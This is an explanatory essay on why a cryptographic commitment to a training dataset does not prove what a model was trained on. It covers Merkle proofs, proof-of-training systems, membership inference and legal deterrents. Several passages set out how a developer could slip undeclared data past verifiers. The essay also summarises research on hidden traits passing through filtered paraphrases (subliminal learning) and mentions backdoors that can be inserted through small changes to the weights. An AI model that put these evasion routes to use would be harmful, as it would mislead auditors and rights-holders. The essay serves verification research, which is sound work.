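# Why a committed dataset does not bind what a model was actually trained on

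## What a dataset commitment fixes and what it leaves open

A dataset commitment is a short value, usually 32 bytes, that fixes the exact contents of a dataset without revealing them. The organisation that trains an AI model (the developer) computes the value from its data and publishes it. If the developer later shows the data to someone, that person can recompute the value and confirm that the data have not changed since it was published. Cryptographers have used commitments for decades in protocols such as coin flips between distant parties, where one side makes its call first and must not be able to change it after the other moves.

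People want commitments to training data because it is hard to check what went into a model. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and nobody can work out the list of training documents from them. Yet a regulator, a customer, a court or the owner of a copyrighted book may need to know which data shaped those numbers. Any such party is a verifier, and cryptographic papers call the developer, who has to convince the verifier, the prover. The verifier often wants to establish an exclusivity claim, which is the claim that the weights came from the committed dataset and no other data.

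Claims about what a model was trained on currently rest on trust and reputation, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) pointed out. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) described the same situation, in which a deployed model comes with no evidence that training on a given dataset produced it, and a dishonest provider could mix in unauthorized data. A dataset commitment does not solve this on its own, because a developer can publish a sound commitment to a clean dataset and train on something else as well.

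### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one sentence or a terabyte of text. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but a good function has collision resistance, which means that nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

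This sensitivity is awkward for text because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes, small differences in wording change a hash completely even when the meaning stays the same. A hash identifies a string of bytes, so two copies of a novel that differ by one space have unrelated hashes.

To commit to a dataset D, the developer picks a random string r and computes

c = Com(D; r)

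In the simplest construction, the commitment c is the hash of a random value r followed by the dataset D. The developer publishes c and keeps r and D. To open the commitment, the developer gives r and D to the verifier, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches c.

A commitment scheme must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals nothing useful about D. This requires the random string, because without it anyone who suspected that D was a particular public corpus could hash that corpus and check whether the result matched c. Binding means that the developer, having published c, cannot find a different dataset and another random string that also produce c. In a hash-based scheme, a second opening would be a collision, so binding follows from collision resistance and depends on what people can compute in practice. No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding,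 because if only one dataset could open c, an opponent with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility.

Commitment schemes sometimes fail to bind. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or claims. One was a lattice-based commitment that opens to every message with probability one, so it does not bind the committer to any message. In December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. A verifier therefore has good reason to ask which scheme a developer used. But even a flawless scheme would leave a gap between the commitment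 and the training run, so we assume one from here on.

### Merkle roots and membership paths

To open a commitment to a whole dataset, a developer must hand over the whole dataset, which few will do. A Merkle tree lets them reveal one record at a time. The construction is old and widely used. For example, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies it for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

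For a dataset of four records, d1 to d4, the developer hashes each record to get four leaves, h1 to h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 together to get h34, and h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root. The specification of Laurie and colleagues also puts a zero byte in front of every record and a one byte in front of every pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a record. Changing any record changes its leaf and every node above it, including the root, so the root commits the developer to all the records and their order.

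To show that d3 belongs to the dataset, the developer provides d3 and its membership path, the hashes h4 and h12. The verifier hashes d3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and checks that the result equals the published root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the path. A tree over about 8 million documents needs a path of 23 hashes, because 2 to the power 23 is about 8.4 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the path is 736 bytes, and a laptop can check it in well under a second.

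Website certificates are public, so a certificate log doesn't need to keep its records secret. Training data are often private, and a plain tree reveals a little about them. Because h4 is the hash of a neighbouring record, a verifier could test guesses about that record against it. The developer can prevent this by adding a fresh random string to each record before hashing. The developer can also commit to the data's sources, preprocessing and licences as well as the text, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025).

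### What happens in a training run

Training begins from starting weights, W(0), which are either random numbers or the weights of an earlier model. A program known as the data loader reads a small group of records, a batch, from storage. The training program measures how badly the current weights predict that batch and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it takes the next batch. Each step has the form

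W(t+1) = Update(W(t), batch, settings)

The settings include the learning rate, which controls the size of the nudge. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes the step in nearly the same way but also tracks the optimizer's state, typically running averages of earlier nudges, which passes from step to step along with the weights. Re-running a step exactly requires both the weights and the optimizer's state.

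In this formula, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a single extra batch anywhere in the run changes all the weights that come after it. Each step outputs only another list of numbers of the same length, with no label identifying the batches used to produce it.

Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a training run. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. The checkpoints, data order, settings and random seeds make up a training record, which someone else could use to re-execute all or part of the run. The weights they get will not match the originals exactly, because of small variations in the hardware.

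A current language model usually goes through several kinds of training. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues from existing weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning has the model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Much of the data for reinforcement learning is hard to commit to in advance because it does not exist until the model generates it. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their verification protocol for this reason.

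Their main experiment will serve as the running example. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 124 million parameters, or weights. The training data was OpenWebText, a public collection of text from web pages. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words). The run lasted 18,000 steps, or about 8.8 billion tokens, which is slightly less than one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They ran all their experiments on four NVIDIA A40 graphics processors. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes up about half a gigabyte, and all 18 take up about 9 gigabytes. The Merkle root of the training data would take up 32 bytes.

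### Why every proof still verifies

Suppose the developer of this GPT-2 publishes a Merkle root over OpenWebText, which is D, and announces that it trained the model on D and on nothing else. It does run all 18,000 declared steps. After step 9,000, however, it pauses, feeds in 500 batches of source code from a private collection D', and then carries on as declared. D' is undeclared data. It comes to about 246 million tokens, a little under 3 percent of everything the model saw. (There are many other ways to bring in undeclared data, and the claim has to survive all of them.)

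The verifier now picks 1,000 records of D at random and asks for their membership paths. All 1,000 verify, and so would every other record in D.

The reason is that the check uses only a record, a path and the root. The developer could have computed all of them before training began, and nothing that happened in the cluster afterwards can change them. The same paths would verify whether the developer was honest, trained only on D', or never trained a model at all, so the verifier cannot use the check to distinguish these cases.

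Some of the confusion comes from the word "binding", which in ordinary speech would mean that the developer has promised to use the dataset. In cryptography, it means that the developer cannot later open the commitment c to a different dataset, such as a tidier one. Since c = Com(D; r) is computed only from the dataset D and the randomness r, it establishes nothing about the weights W, including whether they were trained on D.

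Choi and colleagues write D* for the data that actually produced the weights and D for the data the developer reports. A commitment fixes D, but it doesn't show that D equals D*, because that depends on what data the training run used.

An obvious repair is to commit to the weights as well. This does pin down which model the claim is about, and a verifier should want it, but it leaves the gap where it was. The definition of a valid proof of training that Melissaris and colleagues give shows why. They work with XGBoost, a method that builds predictions out of many decision trees, but the logic carries over to any model M. Their definition has three conditions:

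- C_M = Com(M; r), so the first commitment contains the model
- C_D = Com(D; ρ), so the second contains the dataset (ρ is another random string)
- M = Train(D), so running the training algorithm on the dataset gives the model

Any model paired with any dataset can satisfy the first two conditions. A developer could commit to its GPT-2 and a collection of cake recipes, then open both commitments successfully. Signing the two values together or hashing them into one doesn't help, since a developer can do that with any pair. Only the third condition, which is a statement about a computation, connects the model to the dataset, and proving it takes far more computation than proving either of the others.

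A developer could also exaggerate how much data it had used by listing d3 in D and never training on it, because a membership path for d3 shows only that d3 is in D. Akgül and colleagues usefully distinguish the datasets that were eligible for training from the batches and updates that a run actually used. A commitment is the developer's own list of what was eligible.

Proofs of absence have the same limit. Suppose a novelist asks whether her book is in the training data. If the developer has sorted the leaves of its tree by hash, it can prove that the book is not in the tree by showing her two neighbouring leaves, one with a hash just below her book's and one with a hash just above. (This requires leaves without secret random strings, and some assurance that the whole tree is sorted.) The proof shows that this exact sequence of bytes is absent from D, but not that the book was absent from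 training. She would receive the same valid proof if the developer kept the novel in D', or if D itself contained a copy with one extra line break.

Liu and Sharma's "exclusion queries" check whether a training run left out a given sample. Their system answers them from a chain of signed records, one for each update. Each record links a fingerprint of the weights before the step, a hash of the batch, and a fingerprint of the weights after it. The system searches this log of the run for the sample, whereas the novelist's proof used a list of files. The verifier then needs grounds to believe that the log is complete and true. Liu and Sharma try to supply them by replaying randomly chosen steps and by assuming that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records.

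Several methods try to establish the missing link between D and W. A verifier can replay parts of the training record. Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every training step without revealing the data or the weights, or they can cover a sample of steps and be backed by observation of the cluster's network. Trusted hardware can measure the data as the data loader reads them. An outside party can also take custody of the data, the cluster or the whole run.

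## The claim to be proved and the routes by which undeclared data reaches a model

A verifier who picks a method first may end up with a sound proof of the wrong statement, because researchers use the phrase "proof of training" for several different things. It is safer to write the exclusivity claim down and then ask which method supports each part of it. The claim has four parts:

- Statement A: the developer knows a dataset D that opens the commitment c.
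- Statement B: W = Train(D, W(0), seed, settings). In words, running the declared program on that dataset, from the declared starting weights, gives the weights W.
- Statement C: the starting weights, the seed and the settings carry no influence from other data.
- Statement D: the model in service has the weights W.

(D on its own still means the dataset.) If any of the four is missing, undeclared data has a way in.

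### What each statement adds

Statement A needs a proof because a developer could publish a 32-byte commitment without having a dataset that matches it. The developer could publish 32 random bytes or copy another company's commitment. Melissaris and colleagues rule this out in their definition of a sound proof, which requires that anyone who can produce a valid proof knows a suitable dataset. The developer does not have to show that dataset to the verifier.

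Melissaris and colleagues could write statement B as M = Train(D) because their training algorithm takes only a dataset as input. Training a neural network also requires starting weights, a seed and settings, and a proof of statement B takes these as given. In *zkDL* (2023), a zero-knowledge proof system for training neural networks, the developer commits to the data, the labels and the starting weights together. A valid proof shows that the result follows from those inputs, whatever they were.

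An extreme case shows why statement C is needed. Suppose the developer has already trained a GPT-2 on private source code. It declares those weights as W(0), sets the learning rate to zero, and runs 18,000 steps on OpenWebText. No step changes the weights, so W equals W(0). Statements A and B are both true, but everything the model learned came from the private code. A verifier would spot a learning rate of zero, but a very small one would have nearly the same effect. Choi and colleagues likewise point out that a developer can easily fake a training record by declaring that the run began at its final weights.

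Taken literally, statement C is never true. Engineers choose a learning rate because it worked on earlier models, and those models learned from other data. The verifier therefore has to write statement C as a limit on how much can pass through each input. A choice among N options can carry at most log2(N) bits of information about whatever guided the choice, which gives a rough ceiling:

- If the developer can choose the starting weights freely, the GPT-2 run has 124 million numbers of 32 bits each, or about half a gigabyte. That is enough room for a whole trained model.
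- If a public random number generator produces the starting weights from a 32-bit seed, the ceiling is 32 bits.
- If the developer tries 100 settings and keeps the best, the ceiling is under 7 bits.

Choi and colleagues get close to the 32-bit case. In their scheme, the developer hashes every record, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer can still run several experiments by changing its number, but changing any record also changes the starting weights and the order.

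The training program can also hide data, since a programmer can write a long table of constants into it. Liu and Sharma cap the length of the update function so that information used in training has to come from the declared data. In practice, they measure the length of the code after converting it to an intermediate format. They also give the verifier the complete initial state, which includes the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Including the optimizer's state is sensible because the widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so a developer who could choose them freely would have twice as much room to hide data there as in the weights.

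Statement D connects all this to the model that people use. For the GPT-2 run, a claim that a verifier could work with might read:

> We know a dataset that opens this Merkle root. Running this program on it for 18,000 steps gives weights with this hash. The starting weights and the data order come from this public generator, with a seed made from the record hashes and a 32-bit number we chose. The model at this address uses those weights with nothing added.

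### What existing proofs cover

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts zero-knowledge systems by what they certify. Proofs of inference show that an output came from a committed model on a given input, which supports statement D. Proofs of training show that each update used the committed data and weights, which is statement B. Another class certifies some property of the training or its result without covering every operation.

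Some systems in this last class are also called "proof of training". With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer proves that its committed weights reach a stated value of the training objective on a public set of texts. The developer cannot swap in other weights or exaggerate the value. But weights trained on any dataset could reach that value, so the proof does not establish statement B. Proofs of this type are attractive because, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation they require does not depend on the number of training steps.

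A ledger can also seem to prove more than it does. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one that records a Merkle root of the training documents' identifiers, commitments to the initial and final weights, and a hash chain linking the entries between them. An auditor can recompute the root, replay the chain and confirm that the final weights are the ones claimed. The paper states that these checks do not verify that the training was executed correctly. The auditor learns that nobody has edited the ledger, but must still take the developer's word for statement B.

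### The routes

The table below lists the main ways undeclared data can reach the running example's GPT-2 or its users, and the statement each one makes false.

| Route | Example | Statement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra records or batches | The developer mixes private code into the declared batches, or runs 500 batches of it between them | B |
| Starting weights from an earlier model | W(0) comes from a model that learned from private code | C |
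| Fine-tuning after the proved run | The developer proves W, trains it further on private code and serves the result | D |
| A different model in service | The developer proves W and serves something else | D |
| Reinforcement learning | The model trains on its own scored outputs, which did not exist when the developer published c | A, or B if c covers only the earlier data |
| Preprocessing | The developer commits to raw web pages and trains on a filtered and rewritten version | B, and also C if the filter learned from other data |
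| Synthetic records | A model that learned from private code writes some of the committed records | None |

To rule out extra data during the run, a proof has to cover the contents of every batch and show that each step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced. Otherwise the developer could prove 18,000 steps and still train on private code between step 9,000 and step 9,001. Choi and colleagues describe a larger version of this trick, in which the developer joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another. The final model can then have learned from anything in the unreported first half of its real run. Statement B fails where the two runs are joined, because no declared batch turns the last checkpoint taken from the first run into the first checkpoint taken from the second. If the developer instead declared the late checkpoint as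 its starting weights, statement B would hold but statement C would fail.

Developers ordinarily start from an earlier model when they fine-tune. A developer who fine-tunes another company's published model usually cannot say what that model was trained on, and so can honestly claim only that the new weights came from those starting weights and the dataset D. If the earlier model has an exclusivity claim over a dataset D0, the two claims combine to cover D0 and D together. With trusted hardware, the developer can chain signed statements from one stage to the next in this way. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) begins with pretraining for this reason, and calls it the root of trust for every model later derived from it. In the paper's proposal, the developer publishes one hash before the run, computed from the training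 specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights, W(0). The hash fixes W(0) but doesn't show that it is random, because anyone can hash a trained model as easily as a list of random numbers.

Fine-tuning after the proved run can be hard to notice because some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The developer could serve W together with an adapter trained on private code, and a hash of W would still match. Statement D therefore has to cover everything the service computes with, including adapters. The exclusivity claim does not cover documents that the service looks up and places in the prompt, because they influence the answers but not the weights. A verifier who cares about those documents needs a separate claim.

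If the developer lets people download the model, anyone can hash the file and compare. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that people who use a model over the internet can't check which model they are getting, and may be getting a cheaper one than they paid for. A proof of inference shows which model produced the answer it accompanies, but doesn't cover the next answer.

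The developer has to choose which file to commit to, because the data changes during preprocessing. Someone extracts text from web pages, removes duplicates, filters out poor material and converts the rest into tokens. If c covers the raw pages, a proof of statement B must include all these steps in Train. If c covers the final tokens, the proof is easier, but an author who wants to know about her book must take the developer's word for how the tokens relate to any page she would recognise. Balan and colleagues' survey found that current pipelines do not make preprocessing fully verifiable. Preprocessing tools can also bring in other data. A quality filter is often a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually gets its vocabulary from a collection of text. Both count as settings, so they fall under statement C.

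Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these routes to fit into the claim. The developer can treat generating the model's outputs as part of the training program, so that the outputs follow from the weights, the prompts and the seed, and can commit to the prompts in advance. However, whatever scores the outputs also shapes the weights. If the scorer is a second model that learned from human ratings, those ratings are undeclared data unless the scorer has its own claim about its training data. If the model browses the live web during training, the developer cannot commit in advance to what it will read.

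A developer can also commit to its data in stages. Choi and colleagues extend their seed construction to datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each. This works only if each dataset is large enough that the developer can't search through the possible orders for one it likes. Their protocol still excludes reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave it out of their design as an open problem, though they note that the abilities of leading models increasingly depend on it.

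### Whether the developer's other training runs matter

Suppose that statement B holds exactly and statement C also holds, but the developer trained forty other models on private code last year. Does that invalidate the claim?

Anyone who runs the declared program on the committed dataset, with the same starting weights, seed and settings, will get W, just as they would if the private code had never existed. The exclusivity claim is best read as a claim about a function, namely that these inputs produce these weights. A much stronger claim, about history, would be that no computation on the way to these weights read anything else. To prove that, the developer would have to account for everything its computers did.

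A model's weights cannot prove what data it was trained on. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied developers who promise to remove a person's data from a trained model. They argued that two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same weights, because a training step uses only the average of the changes computed from its records, and different batches can have nearly the same average. They concluded that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular algorithm. Statement B is a claim of this kind.

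Thudi and colleagues went further and argued that even a complete training log cannot prove that a given record was absent, because a developer could replace the batches that contain it with others that have the same effect. This is called data forging, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the replacements leave measurable errors. The objection is weaker if the claim is about a function, because if the replacements were exact, a verifier who trained on the new dataset would also get W. It is still troubling that the developer chose the new records to imitate the old data, which therefore shaped the new dataset without entering the computation.

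The argument also depends on the word "exactly". If the verifier accepts any weights within some distance of what the declared run produces, the developer can alter the weights within that distance and still pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss attacks that change the weights only slightly, and that such changes could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The written claim should therefore state the tolerance.

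For some simple models, the verifier does not need to check how training reached W. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the data determine the lowest loss that training can reach. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for the developer to prove that its model is close to the optimum for the committed data. This proof also prevents the developer from biasing the model through its choice of seed. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the verifier still needs statement B for neural networks.

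Some verifiers do need the history. A novelist may object to the copying of her book even if the book had no effect on W. A proof that W follows from OpenWebText does not establish whether the developer copied her book for a model it later discarded.

### Other data inside the committed dataset

All four statements can be true even if other data informed the developer's choices. The choice of seed and settings can carry only a little information, as the ceilings above show, but that can be enough to inflate a model's score on one benchmark. Selecting the records can carry far more. If a developer starts with 16 million documents and keeps 8 million, the selection can encode up to about 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of what a model would learn from the selection, but a filter trained on private code could favour pages that resemble that code.

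A developer who can write the records has even more ways to get undeclared data into the model. It could use a model that was given the novelist's book to retell every chapter in new words, and then commit to the retellings. The book itself is not in D, so a proof of its absence verifies, and the weights are exactly what training on D produces. Statements A to D all hold, but the model has still been trained on the book's plot, characters and much else.

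In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference through training data without a reader noticing. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal.

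When the first model had been told to love dolphins, the second chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on neutral paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The effect hardly weakened when the sentences insulted the animal. Paraphrases of attacks on dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points.

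This effect is called subliminal learning, and it is not clear how widely it occurs. Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and both of their models were copies of the same one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains an adapter. If that is right, the effect might not appear when a developer trains all the weights. But testing for only one trait may understate the problem. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that models trained on number sequences from another model sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the original one. The retold novel is a more pressing problem for a verifier because it does not depend on a subtle effect. The dolphin experiment mainly shows that reading the committed records is not a complete defence.

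Proof-of-training papers commonly deal with this by assuming that the developer did not engineer the dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to certify that a model will do well on new data, explicitly assumes that the committed dataset is authentic, so that the developer cannot craft, replace or modify it at will. It excludes forged datasets from the attacks it considers, and describes the assumption as consistent with the existing literature on proofs of training. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that cryptographic certificates for models can give false assurance when their assumptions do not hold.

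This assumption is reasonable for a researcher who wants to study the computation separately, but a verifier has to find someone who can make it true. Tan and colleagues suggest outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs. An early proposal, *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), gives the job to a trusted body such as a government agency, which checks both the quality of the dataset and the training before it endorses the pair of weights and data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic records came from and testing the model that generated them. The verifier can build this into the written claim by asking the developer to name the source of every record and, for each synthetic one, the model that generated it. That model then needs its own exclusivity claim, or the verifier has to accept that the model's training data also helped shape W.

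## What a commitment is worth as evidence when nothing else is proved

Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to a clean dataset and states that it trained its model only on that dataset, but offers no further proof. This is still more than most verifiers get. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, observed that developers typically make general claims about their training data that nobody can check. A commitment at least makes the claim specific enough that it could be shown to be false.

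### What the published value establishes

Once the developer opens the commitment, the verifier knows that the dataset existed when the developer published c. This requires an outside record of the date, such as a public log that only allows additions, like the ones for website certificates, because a developer can backdate a page on its own website. The date is most useful if it comes before the training run, when the developer has to guess what people will complain about later. A developer that commits afterwards has had time to look for embarrassing records and leave them out.

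Because the commitment is binding, the developer also can't delete a novelist's book from the dataset after she complains and show her only what remains. But the developer has to attach the commitment to a particular model. Otherwise it could publish ten commitments to ten versions of the dataset and open whichever one suited it.

Finally, anyone who later gains access to the developer's logs, staff or storage has a fixed statement to test. "We trained this GPT-2 on the dataset with this Merkle root and on nothing else" is much easier to contradict than "We trained on publicly available data", which is hard to contradict even with full access. In the running example, an investigator with the storage logs could look up every file that the data loader opened and find that the private code in D' has no membership paths. The cluster's job records might show time for 18,500 steps where the developer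 declared 18,000. An engineer who had set up the extra 500 batches could confirm that the declaration was false.

### Why a false claim can be expensive

A developer's legal risk comes from the statement it publishes with the 32-byte commitment, not from the commitment itself, so a verifier should insist on a definite statement. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which could cover a false statement about training data if it mattered to customers. A customer who signed a contract because of the statement may also have a claim for misrepresentation.

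A lawsuit can force the developer to hand over its records. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand the other's documents and electronic files. Under Rule 37(e), if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the court may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to that party. Such evidence reached the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors against an AI company. The court's June 2025 order describes, source by source, how the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

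The people who ran the training job also know what went into it. The US False Claims Act lets someone who knows of fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. An engineer whose employer sold a falsely described model to a federal agency could have a strong reason to come forward.

These costs depend heavily on who the developer and the verifier are. A startup with no assets has little to lose, a foreign developer may be out of the court's reach, and a government that wants to check a rival country's model can't demand documents. Jain and colleagues distinguish commitment, by which they mean making an undertaking known to everyone involved, from accountability, which means holding people to it. They point out that commitment alone does nothing about people who don't respect their undertakings, which is also true of cryptographic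 commitment.

### A worked example with invented figures

How much a published commitment should change a verifier's mind depends on how much more often honest developers publish one than dishonest developers do.

All the figures here are invented. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 developers used undeclared data, so the verifier starts with a 20 percent suspicion. Of the 800 honest developers, 90 percent publish a commitment, which makes 720. Publishing a hash costs almost nothing, so 80 percent of the dishonest ones publish too, which makes 160. The chance that a developer with a commitment used undeclared data is then

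160 / (160 + 720) ≈ 18 percent

The verifier has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that dishonest developers fear exposure and only 30 percent of them publish. Then 60 dishonest developers publish alongside 720 honest ones, and the chance that a developer who publishes is dishonest falls to 60 / (60 + 720), or about 8 percent.

| Honest developers who publish | Dishonest developers who publish | Chance of undeclared data if the developer publishes | Chance if it does not |
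|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 45% | 30% | 14% | 24% |

The hash function is the same in every row. The verifier's estimate changes because the consequences of lying keep dishonest developers from publishing a commitment. In the last row, honest developers also hold back, perhaps because they fear that opening the commitment would invite lawsuits over the records in it. The verifier then learns less both when a developer publishes a commitment and when it doesn't.

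The commitment can still affect the cost of lying indirectly. Suppose a developer gains G from undeclared data and loses L if someone exposes it, which happens with probability q. Lying then pays whenever G is greater than q × L. With a gain of $10 million and a loss of $200 million (also invented), lying pays if q is below 5 percent. A fixed dataset makes exposure more likely, because the developer can't adjust its story to fit what an investigator has found. But if nobody will investigate, q stays near zero whatever the developer publishes.

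### Signed provenance statements

Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program, and the same tools work for models. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers record the hashes of their datasets, the training code, the settings and the seeds using in-toto, a standard format for such statements. The developer would sign the statement through Sigstore, a public signing service, and tie it to the hash of the model file. A company that downloads the model would then check the signature automatically before letting the file into its systems. According to the paper, Sigstore has so far largely not covered where data comes from.

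Another option is Content Credentials, signed records that travel with a file and are best known for showing where a photograph came from. C2PA, the industry coalition that maintains the standard, explains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* how a model's credential can list a training dataset as an "ingredient", with its web address and hash. A fine-tuned model would have two ingredients, the earlier model and the new dataset.

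Both schemes mainly defend against an outsider who tampers with the data or swaps the model for a malicious one. A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. That is useful if the verifier trusts the signer, but for the exclusivity claim the signer is the party under suspicion. The GPT-2 developer could leave out D', list OpenWebText as the only ingredient, and sign, and every check would pass because none of them tests whether the list is complete.

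A signature prevents the developer from saying later that a hacker or a careless contractor posted the claim. In the worked example, that might lower the 80 percent figure somewhat, but only if the signer has something to lose.

### Testing the model for data outside the commitment

An outsider with no access to the developer's records can still study the model. To refute the exclusivity claim, they have to show that the model learned from some text and that the text did not reach it through D. If D is public, as OpenWebText is, anyone can search it for the text. If D is private but the developer has given the novelist a proof that her book is not in it, she can use that proof for the second point and only has to show that the model learned from her book.

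The claim that a model was trained only on D is sometimes easy to refute. If a developer published its commitment in January, and the model correctly describes several surprising events from March without looking anything up, then it was trained on something outside D. It is harder to show that a model was trained on older texts outside D. Researchers have mostly tried to do this with membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better.

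*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a membership inference test can't support an accusation that a model trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag a model that had not trained on the text. In principle, the accuser could measure this rate by training many models without the text and counting how often the test flagged them. But an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and training even one more large model would cost too much.

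The usual workaround is to run the test on texts the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that newer articles differ in topic and style, so the model may find them harder for reasons unrelated to training. The comparison also measures the wrong probability. Suppose half of all models trained without the novelist's book would happen to predict it unusually well, but no model would predict the comparison books unusually well. The test would then give a false positive for half of those models, even though its false positive rate on the comparison books would be zero.

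Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but it only works for texts from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected its data long before the official cutoff. Another method compares a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would have included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

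That last objection is weaker against an exclusivity claim. The novelist doesn't need to show that the model trained on her book itself, because training on fan pages outside D would also make the claim false. She only has to rule out D as the source of the model's knowledge. An opened commitment also supplies a full account of the claimed training data, which Zhang and colleagues assume is missing. A verifier with the dataset, the training record and enough money could retrain the model and compare the result with the original. The next section covers these replay methods.

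### Newer membership tests

Statisticians have since tried to give membership inference a controlled error rate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, compare each suspect text with n texts that the model is known not to have seen, and compute

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that look at least as familiar) / (n + 1)

If none of 99 unseen texts looks as familiar to the model as the suspect one, the p-value is 1/100. The method then flags a set of suspect texts while limiting the expected share flagged wrongly. In one test with a target of 5 percent, the actual share was 4.94 percent.

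*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) extends this approach to long documents, where only a few passages may carry a signal. The method scores a document in chunks and combines the scores so that a few strong ones are not lost in the average. It can also test whether a whole collection looks different from unused documents.

Both guarantees hold only if the unseen texts come from the same population as the suspect ones, and Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't ensure this. In Niu and colleagues' case study on books, the presumed training books date from 2021 or earlier and the unseen ones from 2023. Their method also needs some documents whose status the auditor already knows. They suggest getting this information from the developer, which is a problem when the developer is under suspicion.

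Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far of how much a model's behaviour can reveal about its training data, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a published training recipe, using the same data in the same order. The only planned change was to swap in some new documents, one chosen at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original run then served as a near-perfect example of the same model without those documents, which no real accuser would have.

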